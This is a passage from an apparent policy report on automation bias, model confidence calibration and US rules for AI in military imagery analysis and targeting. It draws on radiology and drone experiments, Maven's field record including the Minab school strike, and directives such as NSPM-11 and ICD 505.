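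| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets found with detector | Targets found without | Other objects wrongly marked with detector | Other objects wrongly marked without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

With the 80 percent detector, the analysts found more targets but also marked more objects that weren't targets. Researchers separate a change in willingness to say "target" from a change in the ability to recognise one with a measure called *d′*:

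$$d'=z(\text{share of targets found})-z(\text{share of other objects marked})$$

Here *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The average shares in the first row give a *d′* of 1.16 with the detector and 1.12 without it, so almost all of the change was in willingness. Setter and colleagues also found no significant effect of the detector's reliability on *d′*, though 12 people could be too few to reveal a modest effect.

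The last row of the table matters for rare objects such as launchers, because even a good detector's flags can be mostly wrong when the object is rare. Analysts should know this, but the Israeli analysts who knew that only a third of the rectangles were right found fewer targets than they did with no detector. Knowing that most flags are wrong might make analysts so cautious that they overlook real launchers.

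It is unclear how reliable an aid must be before it helps. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier reviews that put the threshold at about 70 percent. But that figure is an average over many kinds of task, and Monfort cautions against applying it to vehicle identification without further tests.

### Evidence from radiology

Like imagery analysts, radiologists search grey images for rare and important objects, and researchers have tested radiologists more often. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

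Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among more experienced readers, from 81 to 25 percent for the moderately experienced and from 82 to 46 percent for the very experienced.

Experience offered more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had wrongly marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually careful person could have made a large difference.

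A third study is closer to VLMs because a language model generated the advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading risk estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage radiology trainees on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of advanced trainees held steady. Even with accurate estimates, the early-stage trainees put only 44 percent of malignant cases in the right category, so inexperience also contributed to their errors.

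Unlike military imagery analysts, radiologists don't have to contend with deliberate camouflage or decoys. Hospitals also take images from standard angles, and a biopsy often shows what a shadow was, so radiologists get feedback that imagery analysts may never receive. The experiments can also exaggerate the problem. An AI product that is wrong 12 times in 40 would probably lose its users' trust in practice, but Dratsch's readers had only one session in which to learn how unreliable theirs was. Reading studies often include many more cancers than ordinary screening does, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this can shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing.

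### Whether displayed confidence helps

Setter and colleagues expected a detector to be more useful if it gave a confidence figure for each object, because analysts could then accept strong detections more readily than weak ones. Later experiments have not consistently supported this.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended the right one 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and had learned that these phrases meant 90 and 60 percent. Seeing the aid's confidence did not improve accuracy, speed, workload or trust overall.

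The students did use the information. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more of its right recommendations but caught fewer of its wrong ones. When it was only somewhat confident, the reverse happened, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Part of the reason may be that the information often shouldn't have changed the decision. Suppose an analyst must either follow the machine's advice or rely on their own judgment. An analyst who is right 70 percent of the time alone should follow advice that is 90 percent likely to be right and ignore advice that is 60 percent likely to be right. But an analyst who is right half the time should follow the advice in both cases, and one who is right 95 percent of the time should ignore it in both. Showing the confidence figure improves the choice only if the analyst's own accuracy lies between the figures shown and the analyst knows roughly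 what that accuracy is.

This may explain why a confidence display helped pilots in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises. The pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft using a decision aid that was right in 89 percent of high-confidence cases and 25 percent of low-confidence ones. Those who could see the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well because only 25 percent of it was right, but this meant rejecting the correct advice too.

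Changing how an aid expresses its certainty doesn't seem to solve the problem. In experiments described in the same paper, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image had more blue or more orange dots. The aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats helped people use it better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI partners, found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers. Numbers do help readers understand what a writer means by "likely", but they may not help them decide when to disagree.

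Inflated confidence can improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was made people's final decisions more accurate. People had probably been ignoring too much good advice. In the paper's own experiment, adjusting calibrated figures with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and risks, also improved decisions.

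An intelligence agency would have trouble using either approach. If software displayed 95 percent for an identification that had an 80 percent chance of being right, an analyst could copy the wrong likelihood into a report. Inflated confidence would also do the most harm when the model was wrong, such as when it misidentified a decoy.

People might learn to discount an overconfident model. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that was right half the time. In one condition its stated confidence was too high, and the best strategy was to accept answers only when that confidence was above 75 percent, rather than 50 percent. Participants had to work this out from experience. Imagery analysts would struggle to learn the same way, because they seldom find out quickly, if ever, whether a vehicle was a launcher. An agency that has measured the model's error could correct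 the stated confidence before analysts see it.

Analysts still need a measured likelihood for their reports, but an agency shouldn't assume that displaying a calibrated number will prevent automation bias.

### Fluent explanations

A VLM can also explain its answer in several sentences. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes how Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations from language models on 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

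Explaining a model's uncertainty may not make people more cautious. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a model's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and the differences were not statistically significant. In all three groups, people were slightly less confident when the AI was less certain.

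Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. For a VLM, the equivalent might be an accurately placed box around each axle.

Even then, most of the benefit may come from accepting good advice rather than rejecting bad advice. The drone experiment with 131 students also tested a display that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle. With this display, students decided faster and accepted more correct recommendations, but they did not catch more wrong ones, even though the aid's mistakes were visible on the screen.

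### People with AI compared with AI alone

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a better result than the machine would get alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 percent of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence had risen. The AI was correct about 76 percent of the time, and participants knew this. They would have scored about 25 points higher if they had accepted every answer. The sample was small, about 27 people judging by the reported statistics.

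One cause of underusing AI advice is overestimating one's own competence. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, also described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, those who overestimated themselves tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether people and AI reliably catch each other's errors. This is not reason enough for an agency to remove the analyst, because the AI's 76 percent came from questions like those it had answered before, and an enemy can create situations that no test included. An experienced analyst may know that a unit keeps decoys or that its launchers never park on soft ground. The agency would need to measure whether analysts use this knowledge to correct the model or mostly overrule it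 when it is right.

### Remedies

*Judging first.* One possible safeguard is to have analysts record their own identification before they see the model's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this and mostly kept their answers when the AI was wrong. Wrong suggestions did far more damage in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and people differed too much for this comparison to show whether judging first made the difference. The people who scored 37 percent alone also judged first, but they then accepted too little good advice.

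The argument for delaying the flags is stronger for omission errors, because an analyst who has already searched the whole park has at least looked at the places the model missed. Searching first takes time, which agencies hope to save by using the model. One compromise would be to hide the flags on a random sample of images and compare what analysts find with and without them.

*Training.* West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they weren't randomly assigned to training, so training may not explain the difference. Better evidence shows that short courses can teach analysts to judge images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson on telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points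 from 72 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points).

Most of that gain came from recognising real images as real. Earlier courses had often made people suspicious of everything, so they caught more fakes but also rejected more real photographs. Training against automation bias could similarly replace it with algorithm aversion. Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts immediately after the lesson and gave them no machine advice, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to checking a VLM. The lesson used many annotated examples, and a course on a particular VLM could use annotated examples of that model's known mistakes, such as labelling cranes as launchers.

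ICD 505 makes intelligence personnel responsible for analysis that draws on AI. The aircraft experiments did not vary accountability, so they can't show how it affects people's use of machine advice. The cadets earned course credit for finishing the survey whether or not their answers were right. Accountability could make analysts check more carefully, but it could also make them reluctant to overrule a machine if they expect more blame for making their own mistake than for accepting one of the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. If so, analysts may worry more about reporting a launcher that isn't there than about missing a real one.

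*Second readers.* A second analyst helps most if they don't see the VLM's answer. Suppose two readers see a wrong suggestion and each gives the wrong rating 80 percent of the time, as Dratsch's inexperienced readers did. If their errors are otherwise independent, both will be wrong in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the cases where the suggestion is wrong. If the second reader doesn't see the suggestion and would be right 80 percent of the time alone, both will be wrong in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent.

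*Showing alternatives.* The drone experiment comes close to testing whether a list of alternatives helps, because its more detailed display compared the recommended vehicle with the other one. That display made students better overall at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the aid. A VLM's list of possible identifications might also make analysts more inclined to agree if the model puts "launcher" at the top with a high probability and they give the other options little attention.

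### Volunteers and analysts under time pressure

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to see confidence figures or not, and attribute a difference between the groups to the figures. They can also plant errors in the machine's advice because they know the correct answers, which are difficult to establish for images of a foreign garrison. But the size of an effect among students may be a poor guide to its size among an agency's own analysts, who have more skill, more context and more reason to care about the result.

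Time pressure is particularly hard to reproduce. In the nine-country experiment, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Having seven seconds to identify an aircraft in a survey is also unlike being in the tenth hour of a shift with several hundred detections still to review. Analysts may accept flags because they are tired, and a survey with a median length of 12 minutes can't show that.

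AI may also be especially useful under pressure. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people 50 media articles and several intelligence tasks. Those who could use an AI tool to search and summarise text produced better assessments under time pressure, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The tool mainly helped people find and condense information, so the result is limited evidence about how people accept a machine's identification of a vehicle. An article from the CIA (2026) warns that analysts with heavy workloads may accept AI-generated content uncritically, but it did not test this in an experiment.

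Researchers still know little about how analysts interpret the uncertainty that large AI models report. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a plan to show analysts several model outputs and interview them about the uncertainty information. Interviews can reveal what analysts think a "90%" means, but only a test of their decisions can show whether they use it well.

The 2007 Israeli study was the only experiment with machine advice about images that used working military imagery analysts, and it tested 12 of them with a simulated detector. An agency could run a much more informative test with its own staff. It could give them images of vehicles whose identities it knows, including decoys and launchers that the VLM missed, and show different groups no advice, the model's answer, the answer with a measured likelihood, or the answer with an explanation. The test should count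 missed launchers separately from false reports and compare each group with the VLM alone.

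## The record of systems in military use

Public evidence from the field is partial, consisting mainly of officials' remarks and press accounts of unreleased documents. Nearly all of it concerns object detectors or Maven Smart System, Palantir's data platform that commanders use to view intelligence and plan strikes. None of it describes a VLM identifying a target in an image. But it shows how military software has performed outside the laboratory, and in one case it documents failures that ICD 203 and ICD 206 are meant to prevent.

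### Published accuracy figures

Maven was first tested in the field in December 2017, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, where its software searched video from a small ScanEagle drone for people, cars and types of building. Defense One (2017) reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week and a handful of updates. The quick gain is encouraging, but it suggests that the detector needed adjusting to local conditions, so its accuracy might have started low again in the next place.

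The only public figure that includes a model's confidence comes from a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021 and called the program "confidently wrong". Defense One covered his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent.

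On ICD 203's scale, the program reported confidence in the "very likely" range when its accuracy was in the "unlikely" range. The 65-point gap is about the same as the one Ferdous measured in a small VLM under severe simulated darkness. The two systems work differently, but both still reported high confidence on images unlike those they handled well.

Simpson said the problem was the wrong training data, not the algorithm. That is plausible, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so any of these changes could have caused the drop in performance. Simpson also didn't say how many images the test used or what counted as correct. More varied training images would probably help, but they are hard to get. The researcher and former naval aviator Missy Cummings told Defense One that models become brittle when too much of their data comes from one vantage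 point. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but little else, and they can't photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side as a car company can photograph pedestrians. Many developers therefore generate artificial images, which help only if they resemble real ones.

According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers using various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The summary gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear whether snow widened the gap or made the task harder for everyone. The 60 percent figure also doesn't show a decline from the 80 percent of 2017, because identifying tanks is a different task from recognising cars and buildings in drone video.

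An analyst couldn't turn the 60 percent into a likelihood either. Suppose it means the detector flags 60 percent of tanks, and suppose one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. If the detector also flags 2 percent of other vehicles, 23 percent of flagged vehicles are tanks. If it flags 10 percent of other vehicles, only 6 percent are. The published figures don't include the rate of false flags.

The military was already using these detectors in combat. According to a report excerpted by OODA Loop (2024), Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea in the preceding weeks. Locating some real launchers shows the software can be useful, but the account omits how many other objects the software flagged.

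NGA says on its geospatial AI web page that NGA Maven has helped military commands with objectives that include making the models accurate enough to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This seems to describe an achievement, but it could also mean progress towards a goal. The page gives no accuracy figures and identifies no test, dataset or group of people for comparison.

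The claim may well be true. NGA has produced millions of labels for training its models and planned a further labelling effort worth more than $700 million, so its detectors could easily have improved since 2024. But the claim covers detecting, classifying and tracking objects, not naming the exact type of vehicle or judging what a unit is about to do. It also doesn't cover confidence, and a detector could match a human analyst's 84 percent while still assigning 99 percent confidence to its mistakes.

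### How much the Pentagon uses Maven

The United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts this at ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days.

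In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo that made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status, and pushed every military branch to adopt it by September, the Air Force Times reported. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September.

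Reported strike totals don't measure how many targets a model identified. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a program in which staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and which can suggest targets and compare munitions and fuel. According to Albergotti, the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on a list. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. But the Reuters story it links to dates from 20 March, when the war was less than three weeks old, and "supported" could mean that Maven found the target or only displayed the map.

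Even if the software never identifies anything, a small error rate produces many errors when there are thousands of targets. If each of 1,000 targets has a 97 percent chance of being what the military believes it is, which ICD 203 calls "almost certain", about 30 of them are something else. For 13,000 targets, it would be about 390. The 97 percent is hypothetical, because nobody has published the real probabilities. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

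### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The intended target appears to have been a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises an investigation that Bloomberg published on 18 September, which put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

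The best-documented failure is that the intelligence was out of date. US databases had listed the compound as military for years. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a longer account of Bloomberg's findings, is openly hostile to the administration but gives specific details. Commercial satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

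An analyst noticed these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had also bypassed repeated general warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

A well-calibrated model would not have solved this problem. Suppose a VLM examines a nine-year-old image of a compound and correctly gives a 97 percent chance that it is military. If 3 percent of such sites change to civilian use each year, the chance that the site is still military is

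$$0.97\times 0.97^{9}\approx 0.74$$

The identification has dropped from "almost certain" to "likely" without any error in reading the image. The 3 percent is invented, but some such figure applies to every fixed site on a target list, and the model can't allow for it unless someone supplies the image's date. For this sort of reason, ICD 206 lists a source's age among the factors a descriptor may cover.

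There is also good evidence that officials did not properly examine the possibility that part of the compound was a school, which was already in the government's files, in the analyst's 2019 note. Most of the people whose job was to look for such possibilities had gone. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, US Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

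Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that human reviewers also check targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they notice something odd, ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab. This procedure is weak because the software runs only after a person notices a problem, and reviewers who have only an old image have little reason to suspect a change.

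An agency could instead run the comparison on every listed site and have people review the changes. Current VLMs might be good at this, since several did well on the RRS-10K questions about changes. But those questions were multiple-choice, and a new wall inside a compound is much less obvious than many changes. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have also suggested automatically checking sites against services like Google Maps. For Minab, even a simple search might have been enough, since Albergotti notes that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

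Misstated confidence is the only failure that nobody has been able to document, because no public account includes a likelihood or confidence level that an analyst or a program assigned to the target. It is therefore impossible to tell whether someone stated too much confidence or the site stayed on the list with none stated.

### Whether AI was to blame in Minab

Early accounts mostly blamed people rather than the technology. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error the probable one. A week later, Albergotti's sources faulted the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs to compile target lists. Albergotti also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information. That depends on its inputs, since an AI given only the old image and the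 old database entry would probably repeat the error.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review later told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was a factor, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a task that had once taken hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. This resembles the errors of omission that automation bias can cause. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates what the officials described.

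The early and late accounts are largely compatible. People left the wrong entry in the database, and the speed that Maven made possible may have left too little time for someone to catch it. Bloomberg's sources had seen more of the investigation, so their account deserves more weight, but they are anonymous and the review is still secret. Some of them may also have wanted to spread the blame.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This limited defence is fair on the public evidence, since no one has described a malfunction. Former officials whom O'Connor cites also thought the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. After the strike, however, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags "inconsistencies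 and inaccuracies that human review missed". The addition suggests that such a check was feasible and that staff who had counted on one before the strike were mistaken about the software, though it isn't an admission of fault.

A language model may have had some part in the wider targeting work. The Times reported that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. Neither account describes it interpreting satellite images or connects it with the Minab entry. A fluent summary of an outdated record would also be outdated, and readers would have less reason to doubt it if it left out the record's date.

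The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April (CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026), and in May the command's chief told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident was still under investigation, while officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. The report was still unreleased on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

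CNN's sources added that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. They said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, which commanders still launching strikes could have used to avoid mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took time because the failures went back years. Both accounts may be true, but in the meantime an agency building a VLM for the same work can't learn from the most important case on record.

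### A vehicle in Barisha

When US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, one night in October 2019, most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes the incident, drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book, which first revealed Maven's role.

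The survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

The detector seems to have been right that there was a vehicle on the road. The dispute is over who was in it and what they intended, which an object detector that labels vehicles can't determine. If the men were civilians, the error came when the commander, in the middle of a raid, judged the vehicle to be a threat. The account omits the software's score, what the commander saw on the screen, and whether anyone considered that the vehicle might be passing traffic.

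The public record is not enough to establish a reporting failure in this case. The commander may have considered the obvious alternative, that the vehicle was an ordinary car, and rejected it for reasons that remain secret. The case does show that accurate detection can lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. A detector that finds more vehicles gives people more judgments to make, often with little time to make them.

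A VLM could make it harder to tell an observation from a guess about intent. Where a detector outputs "vehicle", a VLM might write "a vehicle approaching the compound, possibly carrying reinforcements", and the commander would receive both in one sentence.

### Somalia after Maven arrived

Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars of the time.

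Shabibi found that US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after that. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published by The Intercept, adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The timing doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Looser rules would likely lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths, with or without better software.

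Civilian deaths per strike would be more informative than total deaths, though not decisive. Suppose 15 strikes killed 6 civilians in one year and 45 strikes killed 18 in a later one. The rate is 0.4 deaths per strike in both years, so there is no sign that targeting became less accurate. Maven could still have contributed to the 12 extra deaths if it found the targets for the 30 extra strikes. If the rate had risen, the cause could have been wrong detections or rules that allowed strikes closer to civilians.

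To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare strikes under the same rules, in the same area, with and without a Maven detection. They can't, because the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified. Comparing Somalia with Iraq and Syria wouldn't help much, since Maven arrived in all three countries in the same month and the wars in Iraq and Syria were changing for other reasons. The available data therefore can't show whether Maven raised civilian deaths or, as its advocates claim, lowered them.

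The public data on Somalia are not enough to establish any particular reporting failure. They cover deaths and strikes, but do not link any strike to the image behind it, the model's score or the other identifications considered. If the military kept those details for each strike, together with what investigators later found on the ground, it could measure how often detections at a given score were right in combat. That would be the most relevant calibration test available, although it would miss vehicles that neither the software nor any person detected.

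## Rules for testing and approving military AI

The main published US rules for military and intelligence AI require agencies to test and monitor their systems and to keep people responsible for the results. None requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy, or software to show that confidence to the user. Several are broad enough for an agency to add both requirements itself, and ICD 505 arguably already requires intelligence agencies to measure how often a model is right. The rules mostly apply to AI in general, so they cover both object detectors and VLMs.

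### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

The current AI policy for all US national security agencies is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the Biden administration's October 2024 policy. Agencies must now make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

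NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor the system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. The memorandum doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty reporting.

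The definitions may still cover calibration, depending on what an agency counts as performance. Suppose NGA requires a VLM to name the right vehicle in 85 percent of test images. A model that is right in 88 percent of them and reports 99 percent confidence every time would meet that requirement and count as reliable. If NGA also required the reported confidence to be within five percentage points of the accuracy, the same model would fail.

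No model can keep its accuracy when netting or darkness hides most of a vehicle, but a good one can lower its confidence or abstain. The Air Force's experimental targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time on unfamiliar images while reporting 90 percent confidence. A program with the same accuracy that reported 25 percent confidence would be far less dangerous, because analysts would know to ignore it. A robustness test that measured only accuracy would give both programs the same score.

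Controllability comes closest to a calibration requirement, because an agency that monitors outcomes has to find out what the flagged vehicles were. If it also stores the confidence figures, it can check them against those findings. But NSPM-11 doesn't specify which outcomes to monitor, so an agency could satisfy the definition by watching only for crashes and slow responses.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Knowing about such software updates would help analysts tell a change in the model from a change on the ground, but NSPM-11 doesn't require whoever approves an update to tell them about it.

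The Council on Foreign Relations article *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the assurance standard precise. The standard specifies which properties a system needs but sets no thresholds for them. The article also notes that the Biden framework sent voluntary frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body, whereas the new policy brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term. In-house testing has an advantage for imagery because agencies hold classified pictures of camouflaged vehicles and decoys that a civilian tester might never see, but outsiders may never see the results.

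### Follow-ups due in September and October

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later documents. Counting from 5 June, those most relevant to testing were due on these dates:

| Document | Due in 2026 | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Secretary of War |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
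| Standard methods for testing and validating AI | 3 October | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | 3 October | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director |
| AI curriculum for national security staff | 3 October | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of War |

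No revised Directive 3000.09 appears to have been published by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it. The status of the other documents is unclear. Officials have to submit the testing methods and the assurance strategy to the White House for review before publication, and they only have to publish the methods "where appropriate". They could therefore have met the October deadline without publishing anything.

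The testing methods would be the best place for a calibration rule. If every agency measured confidence against accuracy in the same way, NGA and a military command could compare their results for the same VLM. The assurance strategy looks less promising because its guidance is meant to set baseline security practices. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, and a model can be secure in that sense but still badly overconfident.

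The curriculum could matter more than it seems to, because it has to cover the limitations of current AI and could easily include a lesson on what a model's "90%" does and doesn't mean.

### ICD 505 after NSM-25

ICD 505, ODNI's January 2025 directive on AI for the intelligence agencies, required their framework for managing AI risk to include at least the practices and restrictions in NSM-25 and its companion document. NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, rescinding it "and associated guidance", so that minimum no longer has a basis. Agencies are supposed to update their own policies to match the new guidance once it exists.

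The rest of ICD 505 doesn't depend on NSM-25 in the same way. Each agency must have a process for approving an AI system for a particular use, so approval to sort images by cloud cover shouldn't extend to identifying launchers. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, tell users how to give feedback on its performance, and have a process for dealing with inaccurate outputs. An audit can meet these requirements without comparing a system's confidence with its accuracy.

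The best argument that calibration is already required comes from the clause telling agencies to design and deploy AI, when relevant, so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. ICD 203 requires analysts to state the likelihood of their major judgments. An analyst who relies on a VLM to identify a launcher can't do that without knowing how often such identifications are right. By this reasoning, an agency that supplies the model without a test record has not enabled its staff to follow the standard.

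An agency could reply that the analyst can disregard the model's figure, look at the image and form an independent judgment. This is reasonable if the analyst has the image and enough time, but not if an analyst elsewhere receives only the machine's identification. It also doesn't apply to products that no person has handled. In those cases, the clause seems to require either a measured likelihood or a plain statement that nobody has measured it. ODNI could clarify this by adding one sentence to the directive.

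ICD 505 also has gaps in its coverage. It binds intelligence agencies, so it covers a VLM at NGA, but the same VLM used by a military command's operations staff falls under Pentagon rules. Free public AI that an agency has not modified is exempt from everything in the directive except the risk framework. If an analyst showed a commercial satellite picture to a free chatbot, the directive would therefore not require the analyst to tell recipients that AI helped produce the data.

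VLMs belong to a broad class of large, general-purpose models called foundation models. *AI Ethics*, a page on the intelligence agencies' public website, lists separate interim guidance on acquiring and using these models.

### What Congress requires of intelligence agencies

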